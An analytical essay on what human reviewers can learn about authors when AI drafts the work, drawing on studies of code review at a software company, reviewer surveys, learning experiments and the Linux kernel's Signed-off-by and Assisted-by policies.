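# Whose Judgment a Reviewer Checks When AI Drafted the Work

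## What a reviewer learns from a document about its author

In a review, one person must approve another person's work before anyone uses, publishes or relies on it. Programmers read each other's proposed code changes, called pull requests, before adding them to a project. Journals send papers to referees. In a company audit, a partner checks the files that junior staff prepared, then signs an opinion for investors. On a railway, an assessor reads an engineer's hazard analysis before the trains run.

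Review works in much the same way for code, papers and audit files. An author submits a work product under their own name, and a reviewer approves it or sends it back. Other people then rely on the approval, usually without having seen the work product and often without the training to judge it. Shareholders, for example, don't open audit files. They know only that somebody approved the work, so the approval is worth only as much as what the reviewer was able to find out.

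Reviewers can no longer assume that a person wrote what they are reading, because large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now draft it. A work product is AI-drafted when a model first produced its substance, not only its wording. The person who submits it is still its author in review, whether they went over every line or read none of it.

### Three questions behind one approval

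An approval may mean that the work is right, that someone competent thought it through, or that a named person will answer for it if it goes wrong. Reviewers have rarely had to say which they meant, because a document from a competent, identifiable person was some evidence of all three. But one can easily be true without another. Code can work by luck, a careful engineer can be wrong, and a manager can sign for something he never understood.

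In *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026) distinguish three reasons to care how a text was produced. Writing can be evidence of something hidden about the writer, such as knowledge or effort. Having to write a text can make the writer think. And the way people produce a text can give it its standing, as when a statute counts as law only if the legislature followed the procedure. They contrast these reasons with what they call an output-oriented account, on which only the quality of the result matters.

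In 2011 President Obama, who was abroad, authorized a machine to sign a bill for him. The White House relied on a 2005 legal opinion that a president may delegate the physical signing but not the decision to sign. A sign-off, a named person's formal statement that they stand behind a work product, depends on the same distinction. It matters little who or what moved the pen if the signer made the decision, but an AI draft makes it harder to know whether they did.

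Some editors would drop the question of who did the thinking. Schuklenk (2026), an editor of the journal *Bioethics* for a quarter of a century, points out in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* that referees assess whether an argument is sound, and that double-anonymised review deliberately hides who made it. He thinks a journal also needs "an identifiable, sanctionable human", whom he calls the guarantor, to vouch for the accuracy of the paper and for its sources, and to face professional consequences if either turns out to be false. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, would have human reviewers judge a 1,500-word brief while AI models recompute the statistics and re-run the code in an appendix of any length. He argues that re-running an analysis is a far stronger check than a tired reviewer skimming the methods section.

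This seems right where somebody can run such a test, and the author's state of mind then adds little. But many work products contain claims that no one can test in time. Whether a list of hazards is complete, or whether a company has set aside enough for bad debts, is a matter of judgment, so a reviewer has to ask whether a competent person exercised any. The same problem partly applies to Schuklenk's guarantor, who has "reviewed, fact-checked and approved" the manuscript. That takes some thinking, and although the threat of sanctions is supposed to make the guarantor do it, the editor cannot see whether it happened.

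The threat of blame sometimes fails. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) uses "unowned judgment" for evaluations and decisions that AI has shaped and that no accountable person or institution is prepared to stand behind. Putting someone's name on the form does not fix this if that person cannot explain the decision. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, borrows the term "liability sponge" for a person whom the law requires to oversee a system that they cannot check in practice. Such a person can take the blame without making the work any safer.

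### Why reviewers read for signs of care

Few reviewers could redo the whole work, so they have to rely partly on its author. *Rethinking Artifact Evaluation for Software Engineering in the Age of Generative AI* (Treude, Poskitt and Hoda, 2026) looks at committees that check the code and data behind research papers. This often takes specialist knowledge, familiarity with particular tools and time to understand a complicated pipeline. Even when the researchers document everything and answer questions, it is hard to reach real confidence within a normal review period. Reviewers therefore check a few parts closely and infer the quality of the rest from how fluent and well organised the text is, how much relevant detail it has, and whether the author's earlier work held up.

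The cues worked because they were hard to fake. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, call an action a "mental proof" when it proves something about the person's mind that others can't observe. One way it can do this is through the effort it requires. If a well-organised document takes a careful author a day and a careless one a week, careless authors will mostly not bother, and good organisation becomes a sign of care. The sign fails when AI lets the careless author write one as quickly as the careful author. If AI halves the time for both, the sign keeps some of its value.

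Suppose a reviewer receives 100 submissions, of which 70 are careful work and 30 are careless. If 90% of the careful ones and 20% of the careless ones read well, then 63 careful submissions and 6 careless ones read well, so a well-written submission has a 91% chance (63/69) of being careful. Bad writing is also informative, since only 7 of the 31 submissions that read badly (23%) are careful.

Now suppose AI makes 90% of the careless submissions read well. There are then 27 well-written careless submissions instead of 6, and the probability that a well-written submission is careful drops to 63/90, or 70%, even though the careful authors have done nothing differently. The reviewer would have given the same probability before reading anything, so good writing no longer helps identify careful work. Neither does bad writing, since 7 of the 10 remaining badly written submissions are careful. If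 AI also lets careless authors submit twice as much, so that 60 careless submissions arrive instead of 30, the probability that a well-written submission is careful drops further, to 63/117, or 54%.

Employers on Freelancer.com, a website for hiring freelancers for one-off jobs, draw inferences about a worker from a written application, much as a reviewer does about an author from a document. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how closely applications for coding work fitted the job advertised. Before AI writing tools spread, an application that fitted better by one standard deviation raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as a bid $26 lower. Well-fitted applications also predicted that the worker would finish the job successfully, but they no longer did so after the tools spread.

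The evidence on research papers is less clear. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints posted up to June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers that showed no sign of AI help, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Their detector worked from abstracts, publication is a rough measure of quality, and they do not claim to have shown causation. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) compares citation and authorship data across groups of papers and finds that AI assistance is not simply a marker of weaker scholarship. The two findings are compatible, since complex writing can stop being a sign of quality even if the papers are no worse. Even a conscientious author can have this problem with his own drafts. In *An author's approval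 has a history*, Kato (2026) finds that AI sometimes improves his English and damages his argument.

Reviewers seem to notice when a cue stops telling them about the author. Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, analysed 124,615 human reviews of submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, from 2018 to 2025. Abstracts with elaborate general vocabulary used to get higher scores (a coefficient of +0.142), but by the end of the period they did not (−0.015). To rule out a change in the papers, Zheng compared the human reviews with machine reviews of the same submissions, all generated in early 2025 with one prompt. The coefficient for the machine reviews barely moved, from +0.080 to +0.082, so the human reviewers had changed.

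It is less clear what reviewers turn to next. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors will fall back on an author's reputation and institution. Reputation would have been a poor substitute on Freelancer.com, where Galdin and Silbert estimate that it and other visible characteristics accounted for only about 3% of the variation in workers' ability. A colleague's ten years of commits is presumably better evidence than a freelancer's star rating, but newcomers have no such record. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of reviewing code. When judging newcomers' AI-drafted changes, respondents said they gave more weight to how the person took part in the current review than to the person's profile. They also wanted a limited scope, reasons that fit the project, tests beyond the automatic ones and someone to maintain the code later.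 These are self-reports about both real and hypothetical cases. Still, most of what respondents wanted is evidence about the person, and a change can be correct without it.

### Juniors, ghostwriters and templates

A sceptic may say that none of this is new. Ministers sign letters that civil servants wrote, judges issue opinions that clerks drafted, and audit staff start from last year's template.

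Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, grants that an AI cannot answer for a paper, but replies that a great many human authors cannot either. Under the standard criteria in medicine, every author must be accountable for all aspects of the work, but in a multi-site trial nobody can verify that everyone collected and analysed all the data properly. He also cites the philosopher Quill Kukla's observation that ghostwriters sometimes seem no worse placed to take responsibility than the real authors.

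This is a strong argument against requiring one person to understand everything, but it does not show that a claim needs no one who understands it. Levy offers a narrower rule under which each contributor answers for their own part. Mirończuk (2026) develops this rule in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, requiring that some contributor be able to understand, justify and defend each claim, even if they could not have produced it from scratch. In a large trial, the statistician can defend the statistics and the chemist the assays, so a reviewer with a question about either has someone to ask. If an author has only skimmed an AI-drafted passage, there may be no one who can answer questions about it. That, rather than who typed the text, seems to be the main difference from ordinary delegation.

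Human ghostwriting could also be improper. In *Ghostwriting the Government*, Dooling (2025) argues that an official with a legal duty to reason can breach it by letting others write the reasons, because writing is closely tied to thinking. In medicine, a professional society quoted by the UK Research Integrity Office (UKRIO) supports full disclosure of a medical writer's role and of who paid for the writing.

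The usual reply to the sceptic is that a human drafter has reasons and can be asked for them. A drafter may also volunteer them. In an essay on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, a hypothetical manager at the US housing department orders an employee to rebut every critical public comment on a rule. The employee may develop qualms while drafting. An AI model given the same instruction, according to the essay, lacks the wider understanding and moral sense to push back. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, describes an actual plan at the US transportation department to have Google's Gemini model do "80% to 90%" of the work of drafting regulations.

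The reply is sound but easy to overstate. Many juniors copy a template without knowing the reasons for its wording, and many keep their doubts to themselves. Models sometimes do object. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) recommends that agencies use their oversight of junior employees as a guide to overseeing AI, with rigorous staff review and procedures to ensure it happens. That is sensible advice for checking a draft, but it leaves open whether the author can learn from the model what they would have learned from the junior.

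### Asking the AI for its reasons

When a partner asks a junior auditor why she put the loss rate at 4%, the partner hears her reason and also learns that she had one. A model will usually give a sensible-sounding answer to the same question, but that answer doesn't necessarily show that anyone had a reason for the figure.

The answer can be valuable evidence that the work is right if it leads to something a person can check. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) says that review in auditing and accounting needs evidence someone can inspect as well as an intelligible rationale, since a fluent rationale may contain unsupported claims. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) proposes a rule that the grounds for each important claim must be checkable without relying on the assurance of the AI that helped develop it. Experiments with human users, as summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026),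 suggest that explanations can make people rely too heavily on an AI's advice, but that they reduce this problem when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A reference to a clause in a lease therefore helps because the reviewer can open it, while three fluent paragraphs on why an estimate is prudent may make the reviewer more confident without making them better informed.

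The model's explanation is not by itself evidence that the author thought the matter through, because an author who understands none of it can forward it. An author may learn the subject from the explanation, in which case the reviewer needs to test what the author now knows. Wojtowicz and DeDeo explain that live questions suit this better than another document, because a written proof has to answer every possible question in advance, whereas an examiner can choose one the author did not expect. Live questions work only if the author answers without access to a model.

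The developer who blogs as ezyang explains the purpose of such questioning in *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs*. He reviews AI-drafted changes to PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and often objects to needlessly defensive code. He writes that he could give his comments straight to the AI if he only wanted the code fixed. He raises them with the author because the author evidently did not agree that the code was bad, and the same person will submit the next change.

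### Automation bias

All of this assumes that the author checks the draft as carefully as they would check a stranger's work, but people often do not. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it deserves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of it in fields such as aviation: people overlook problems that an automated system failed to flag, and they act on its wrong advice. That evidence comes from older systems without AI. For AI, the report cites evidence from decision-making, including medical diagnosis, and adds that the size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

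An AI draft does not prove that its author was careless, because people also often trust AI too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found people ignored useful AI advice more often than they relied on AI too much. In its own question-answering study, people missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI and were misled on 1.7%.

Drafting with AI removes one safeguard. Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, notes that programmers who change unfamiliar code unaided must first understand it, or the attempt fails. Someone approving an AI's change can skip that step and believe they understand the code when they do not. Omissions, such as a hazard missing from a safety analysis, are harder to catch than visible mistakes because the reviewer has no written claim to dispute. The author and the reviewer can also both trust the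 draft too readily. The author accepts it because it looks sound, and the reviewer samples it lightly, assuming the author checked it thoroughly. Shareholders or passengers then rely on two people's approval of work that neither examined closely.

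## Code review at a company where AI came to write most changes

Code review happens in software that keeps a log, so the effects of AI drafting are easier to measure in code than in audits or journals. A team keeps the official version of its program in a shared store called a repository. To change the program, a programmer edits a copy and then opens a pull request, which shows colleagues the lines that would change and usually explains why. Automated tests run on the new version. One or more colleagues read the change, comment on particular lines, and approve it or ask for more work. After approval, somebody merges the change into the official version. A programmer can undo a mistaken change with another pull request, called a revert.

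Finding defects is the obvious purpose of code review, but *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) also lists improving the code, passing on knowledge, keeping teammates aware of each other's work and sharing ownership of the result. A reviewer who has understood a change can repair it when its author is on holiday or has left the company. Tests and AI reviewers can take over some of the search for defects, but they help much less with the other purposes, which depend on a person learning something.

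### The target

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The unnamed company has several hundred engineers and set no limit on their use of commercial AI tools. These conditions are unusually good for AI to raise output, so the researchers treat their estimates as an upper bound, not an industry average.

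The company got there in the tenth month. Its active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

AI's contribution to the increase is harder to measure. Nobody assigned the tools at random, and early adopters were already far more productive than the rest. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's monthly output before and after that developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use had stayed the same. If pressure from the target made everyone open 10% more pull requests in some month, the subtraction removes that 10%. It cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes a developer made in the month of adoption, such as splitting work into smaller pieces.

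The researchers' preferred estimate is that output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached roughly 1.5 times its earlier level as the developer kept using it. Output doubled overall, but the rest of the increase came in early 2026 for all developers at once, so the researchers cannot tell with their method whether AI caused it. Splitting work into smaller pull requests does not seem to explain much of the increase, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

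By the end, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as created by AI, up from almost none. The researchers could not observe how the company applied the label. The label is good evidence that AI drafted most of the code, but it does not show how much thought a person put into any particular change.

### More changes, and the same number of comments

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

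The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39% to about 21%, He and colleagues report. Silent approvals, in which the reviewer approved the change without writing anything, stayed at about 50%, but there were so many more pull requests that the median reviewer was giving about twice as many silent approvals a month.

Percentages alone make it look as if reviewers had cut back. The picture changes if the published shares are turned into rough counts, starting from 100 pull requests before the mandate:

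| | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| A person wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved silently | 50 | 155 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

(The rows do not add up exactly because the shares are approximate.) Reviewers as a group commented on more changes than before, while the median reviewer's output stayed at about three commented reviews a month. They seem to have had a roughly fixed amount of time for careful review, which now had to cover three times as many changes. The number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

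A reviewer may approve a change silently because they read it closely and found nothing wrong, and half of all changes were approved silently even before the mandate. But reviewers probably gave each change less attention after the number of silent approvals per person doubled.

Reviewers do not appear to have given AI drafts less scrutiny than other changes. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those with the AI label were about as likely as others to get a human review. After the mandate, AI-labelled changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. The decline in review therefore seems to be an effect of volume that reached all changes, whether or not AI drafted them. Policy also contributed, because late in the period the company began sending changes through AI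 review and automatic approval. Other projects may be following the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports less human review in open-source AI projects as signs of automation increase.

AI reviewers do not necessarily reduce the work of human reviewers. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied open-source projects on the code-hosting site GitHub after it introduced an AI reviewer in February 2025. Pull requests from people went through faster, but more pull requests arrived, and the maintainers who make the final decision ended up with more work. Most of the automated accounts in their data followed fixed rules and were not AI agents. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in the summer of 2026. Those who used AI for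 reviewing had slightly more difficulty keeping up, probably because people with long queues are the most likely to try it. Most respondents still said that AI had made their reviews better and faster.

### Reverts stayed flat

If human reviewers had been stopping many serious defects, spreading them so thin should have let more of those defects through, and developers should have had to revert and fix more changes. He and colleagues found no such increase. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before, and their share of a developer's own pull requests did not rise when the developer adopted AI. In the 7 and 14 days after an AI-drafted change was in place, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

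The company stopped having people review nearly a third of its code changes and tripled the number it produced, yet the usual warning signs did not change. This is evidence for the view that the author's reasoning matters little if the work can be tested. The AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or the changes that people stopped reading may have been mostly fine, in which case much of the earlier reviewing had found little.

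The evidence is limited even for defects. Developers revert a change when it soon causes trouble and someone traces the trouble back to it, so reverts do not capture undiscovered security holes or code that is merely twice as complicated as it needs to be. The researchers could not match fixes to the lines they repaired. At the level of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests of all kinds. Without the company's list of reported problems, the researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old defects or new ones. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that they cannot rule out gradual harm.

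The revert rate is almost no evidence of whether a team still understands its code. If AI drafts a module for calculating refunds and the module works, it will produce no reverts, even if nobody on the team has ever read it closely. The team will notice that it doesn't understand the module when the refund rules change, or when the module fails and someone has to work out why. Reverting a change doesn't require much understanding either, since a developer can undo it without knowing what was wrong with it.

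A flat revert rate also doesn't show that developers stopped understanding the code, since they may have studied every draft before submitting it. Somebody would have had to ask them to find out. Anyone who expects AI to diagnose problems in the refund module as well as write it will think a gap in their understanding matters less, and nothing in the company's records is evidence against that expectation.

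### What reviewers say they want

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked reviewers about their side of it. The respondents are the same 239 practitioners whose views on newcomers came up earlier. Each answered matched questions, once about pull requests by human developers and once about pull requests generated mainly by AI. On initial trust in the code, 64.9% rated the AI-drafted ones lower, 24.3% rated both the same, and 10.9% rated the AI-drafted ones higher. Several other answers shifted as well:

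| Share of respondents who | Human-drafted | AI-drafted |
|---|---|---|
| approve mainly because they can reason through all the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| block a change if they cannot verify part of it in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| pause a review because ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Reliance on tests fell even though respondents said they run or inspect tests more often when AI drafted the change. These answers are compatible because an AI that misunderstands what the code should do may write a test containing the same misunderstanding, and the code will then pass. A reviewer can therefore find tests useful for exploring a change without accepting them as the reason to approve it. Most respondents fall back on their own thinking. About a fifth said they rewrite or partly rewrite the difficult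 logic to check it, compared with 11.1% for human-drafted changes. In effect, these reviewers redo some of the reasoning that an author would once have done.

Unclear ownership was the only reason for pausing that was clearly more common with AI-drafted work. Weak tests, unclear intent and logic that the reviewer could not follow were about equally common in AI-drafted and human-drafted work. When the researchers asked what authors could usefully supply at the start, 33.9% chose a statement like "I can explain and maintain this change" for AI-drafted work, against 16.3% for human-drafted work. Interest in a named maintainer hardly differed (12.6% and 13.8%). So these reviewers want more than a name. They want somebody to say they understand the code, although that is very easy to say.

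Respondents didn't want an explanation for every change. In their other paper on the same survey, Rahman and colleagues asked how willing respondents would be to accept a change that had passed its automatic tests, with no further explanation. For low-risk cleanup, 73.6% were likely to accept an AI-drafted change and 86.2% a human-drafted one. The largest gap was for refactoring (reorganising code without altering what it does), which 52.3% would accept from a human and only 19.7% from an AI. Tests can show that code still works in the cases someone thought of, but refactoring is supposed to preserve its behaviour in every case. Hardly anyone would accept security-sensitive code without an explanation, whoever had drafted it. Respondents seem to want an explanation roughly when tests alone can't show that a change is acceptable.

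These are also self-reports. The question about AI came second each time, which may have encouraged respondents to draw a contrast. Experiments that put an AI label on code have had mixed results. The 43.9% who say they would block a partly unverified AI draft are also somewhat at odds with the company where reviewers silently approved half of all changes.

I don't think either group need be misreporting.

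Many of the survey's respondents came from open-source projects, where a maintainer can reject a stranger's code with few consequences. It is more awkward for an employee to block a colleague's change while the company is counting merged pull requests. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 42% said they felt pressure to review faster more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 13% said less often. One developer they interviewed said of people submitting changes, "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

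### Where the other surveys differ

Rahman and colleagues' respondents describe going deeper into the logic of AI-drafted changes. At the large company that Newman and colleagues studied, 71% of respondents said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. The two studies used different questions, so both findings could be true. A reviewer may believe that approval is justified only after working through the critical cases, but in practice look mainly at the design. Some of the company's developers welcomed the shift because AI now fixes the small errors. Others no longer had time for anything else. Reviews that were less thorough than the reviewer wanted had become more frequent for 47% of respondents and less frequent for 19%.

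In the same survey, 49% of respondents said that authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change since AI-assisted coding arrived, while 26% said less often. Yet 47% said that descriptions lacking the context a reviewer needed had become rarer, and only 20% said they had become more common. A reviewer can now receive a clear description of a change from an author who could not explain it. Still, only 24% of respondents said that the author could not explain the change in at least half of the relevant cases.

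Newman and colleagues also interviewed 24 developers, most of whom they chose for their heavy review loads, and the responses were more negative than in the survey. Interviewees complained of authors who repeated old mistakes, mishandled comments or showed little respect for a reviewer's time. Survey respondents said all of these problems had become less common. The researchers suggest that people who review a great deal may run into them more often. If so, a company-wide average will understate the problems its busiest reviewers face.

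The results on shared knowledge are mixed. Most respondents (62%) agreed that exchanges with authors now felt less like chances to mentor them, but they split almost evenly, 43% to 38%, on whether review had become less valuable for keeping up their understanding of the code.

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a mixed-methods study of professional developers, links incomplete checking of AI output to a weaker sense of ownership and poorer comprehension. It also describes how a team's shared conventions can help developers understand code. A developer who knows how the team always handles errors or lays out a module can presumably follow a new change without having studied each line. This would make line-by-line reading less essential than the other surveys imply, at least in a team whose AI tools follow its conventions. The study also found that senior developers are not necessarily skilled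 at AI-assisted development, so a reviewer cannot safely assume that an experienced author has checked the draft well.

### When the reviewer is the first to read it

The company's figures and the complaints about authors describe different problems. Greiler, who has advised developers on review for more than ten years, calls them surrender and exploitation in *When Agentic Coding Breaks Code Review*. Surrender happens when reviewers still believe in review but cannot keep up, so changes wait, get a superficial approval or go through unread. Exploitation happens when the author leaves the first serious reading to the reviewer. Greiler also uses "exploitation" for cases where the author may well have checked the work but the reviewer has no credible way to tell.

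Surrender can happen on a team even if every author is conscientious, because reviewers still need time to work out what a good change does. The doubled load and extra silent approvals at the company He and colleagues studied fit this description well. Their records cannot show exploitation, because a log of pull requests doesn't record whether the author read the code before submitting it. Hiring more reviewers would help with surrender but would do little about exploitation, beyond adding people to read the code that authors skipped.

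The interviews by Newman and colleagues include examples of the second problem. One reviewer described asking authors why they had not done something another way and hearing "AI just did this and I left it like that." Another spent a long time trying to coach an AI through comments to the change's nominal author, who passed them on, but the AI never got the change right.

### Whether authors understand what the AI wrote

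Two randomized experiments suggest that authors often don't come to understand the code just by prompting the AI and looking over the result.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The library was new to them, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years. A random half could use a chat assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. Those with the assistant scored 17% lower and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. According to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the gap was largest on questions about debugging. An author needs that skill to notice that an AI's draft is wrong.

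The quiz tested whether people had learned the library, not whether they could explain the code they had handed in. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to what a reviewer would ask. In the study, 54 computer science students built a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. One group had an AI agent that edited their code directly. The other had a chatbot that offered only short generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards the students answered twelve questions about their own code, with most of it hidden, and then extended the program without the agent.

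The students with the agent produced more accurate pages in less time, but scored much lower on the questions. They did slightly better at extending the program, but only because they started from better code. When the researchers adjusted for that, the students with the agent did worse.

In the chatbot group, students who knew more about web programming at the start built more accurate pages. In the agent group, nearly everyone built an accurate page regardless of what they knew, but those who knew more still understood their code better. The accuracy of a student's page was almost no help in judging how well the student understood it, so a reviewer who saw only the finished pages could not have picked out the students who could explain theirs.

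These experiments provide limited evidence. Both used models that are now well out of date and small tasks that nobody would have to maintain. The students did not know they would be asked questions about the code, whereas an engineer who may have to repair it at night has a motive to learn it. Some questions tested memory of which elements the code contained, which a working programmer can look up. The researchers did not find the same deficit on one of the four types of question, predicting what would happen if a piece of the code changed, which is arguably the type closest to what a maintainer needs.

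How people used the AI also mattered a good deal. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six patterns. Those who let the AI generate code and then asked it questions until they understood the result averaged 86% on the quiz and took about 24 minutes. Those who delegated the whole job averaged 39% and took 19.5 minutes. These averages are shaky because only 26 people were spread over the six patterns, and those who asked questions may have been better programmers to begin with. But Balepur and colleagues also found that students who pasted in the task description and accepted edits automatically tended to understand less. An author can evidently let AI draft the code and still understand it by spending a few extra minutes.

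It is hard to show a reviewer that those minutes were spent. Of the changes to working practice that Newman and colleagues asked about, respondents most often rated it helpful to expect authors to review their own changes before submitting them. Greiler warns that a ticked box or an AI-written summary is not proof, and wants reviewers to see what the author understood, chose and verified. Asking the author about a difficult case would reveal some of that. But reviewers seem to ask less often when AI drafted the change, which is when they most need to. Rahman and colleagues found that 70.9% ask for clarification when checking difficult logic in a human-drafted change, and 50.0% when AI drafted it. One respondent explained that "with AI-generated code there's no author intent to appeal to".

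## The Linux kernel's sign-off rule and its tag for AI assistance

About a third of the reviewers whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed wanted authors to state that they could explain and maintain their AI-drafted changes. The Linux kernel project has asked for a signed statement with every change since 2004, but that statement is about whether the author has the right to submit the code.

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, which runs on most web servers and, as part of Android, on most phones. Developers email proposed changes, called patches, to public mailing lists. Maintainers each look after one part of the kernel, such as networking or memory management. They pass the patches they accept up to Linus Torvalds, who started Linux in 1991 and still makes the final decisions. Each patch has a commit message, which stays permanently in the code's history. A series of patches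 also has a cover letter, an introductory email that is kept in the list's archive but not in the code's history. Much of the argument about AI in 2026 was over which of these two texts should mention it.

### What a Signed-off-by line certifies

In 2003 the software company SCO sued IBM, alleging that IBM had put SCO's Unix code into Linux. The kernel project had no systematic record of who had vouched for each contribution. Torvalds responded the next year with the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short text that contributors accept by ending their commit message with "Signed-off-by:" followed by their name and email address.

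The signer certifies that they wrote the contribution, in whole or in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's open-source licence; that they based it on earlier work whose licence, as far as they know, allows them to submit it; or that they received it from someone who certified one of these things and passed it on unchanged. Maintainers add their own sign-off line when they forward a patch, so the patch collects a chain of names on its way to Torvalds.

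The sign-off doesn't require the signer to understand the code. A developer can truthfully sign off on a routine copied from another free program with a compatible licence without knowing how it works. Even if the code is flawless, the sign-off is false if the developer wrote it at work and doesn't have the employer's permission to release it. The kernel has a separate line for technical judgment, Reviewed-by, which people add when they have examined a patch and think it is ready.

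In practice, the Signed-off-by line does more than the certificate's wording suggests. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* explains the DCO as a way to have a human accountable for every patch. That is a fair account of how maintainers use it, since they can see from the line whom to write to when the code breaks, though not whether that person will be able to help.

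AI drafting also makes the narrow claim about rights harder to certify. A model can reproduce code from its training data without the accompanying licence, and the person signing usually cannot tell.

### The policy that shipped with Linux 7.0

About 30 kernel developers meet once a year at the invitation-only Maintainers Summit. They agreed on an approach to AI at the 2025 summit. Sasha Levin then posted a policy to be included in the project's documentation (*[PATCH v2] docs*), and the policy shipped with version 7.0 in 2026.

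The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding a Signed-off-by line, because only a human can legally certify the DCO. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own Signed-off-by line and take "full responsibility for the contribution". This requires much more than the DCO does. Nobody can properly review kernel code without understanding it, so requiring review comes close to requiring that the submitter understand the code.

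But the author makes no separate statement that they did the review. They add the same sign-off line contributors were adding in 2004, and a maintainer can't tell from it whether the author spent two minutes or two days on the draft.

The original policy also asked for an Assisted-by line, or tag, giving the AI tool, the model version and any specialised analysis programs. Here is an invented commit message with the tag that the policy gave as its example:

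```
net: widget: free the receive buffer when setup fails

widget_open() allocates a buffer and then requests an
interrupt. If the request fails, the function returns
without freeing the buffer. Free it first.

Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
Signed-off-by: Ana Ruiz <ana@example.org>
Signed-off-by: Tom Berg <tom@example.org>
```

Ruiz is the author and Berg is the maintainer who forwarded the patch. Coccinelle and sparse are programs that search code for known kinds of mistake. The tag shows that Ruiz used Claude, but not whether Claude found the leak, wrote the fix, wrote the message or did all three. It also doesn't show whether Ruiz checked that no other function already frees the buffer.

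At first, the script that checks patches for formatting errors did not recognise the tag, as Levin (2026), in *[PATCH v2] checkpatch* pointed out in March, so a contributor who followed the new rule got an error message.

A later addition to the policy covers bugs that an AI finds. For any non-trivial bug, the assistant must try to build a reproducer, a test that makes the bug happen. It must also write and test a fix, state plainly what it could not do, and leave the sending to a human. The Linux kernel documentation explains that maintainers were wasting too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes. A maintainer who can run a reproducer and watch the machine crash doesn't need to know whether the sender understood the bug. But the reproducer does little to explain why the author fixed the bug in one place and not another, which the maintainer may still want to know.

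### The objections to the tag

Jori Koolstra (2026) says he set off the dispute of July 2026 when he read the policy and followed it by naming a model on some clean-up commits.

In an email to the list on 1 July, Christian Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* complained that the project's history had started to serve as free advertising for AI companies. He saw no benefit in knowing which model a developer had used, and wrote that most people outside the core contributors didn't disclose their AI use anyway. He would have preferred to drop the requirement, but proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", which would still alert reviewers who wanted to take extra care. A November 2025 draft, which Kees Cook had quoted in a reply on the list, included "Assisted-by: AI" among its bad examples because it was too vague.

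Other developers had practical reasons to leave out the model's name. Theodore Ts'o noted that some contributors use unreleased products whose names may not be public (quoted in Mauro Carvalho Chehab's reply, 2026).

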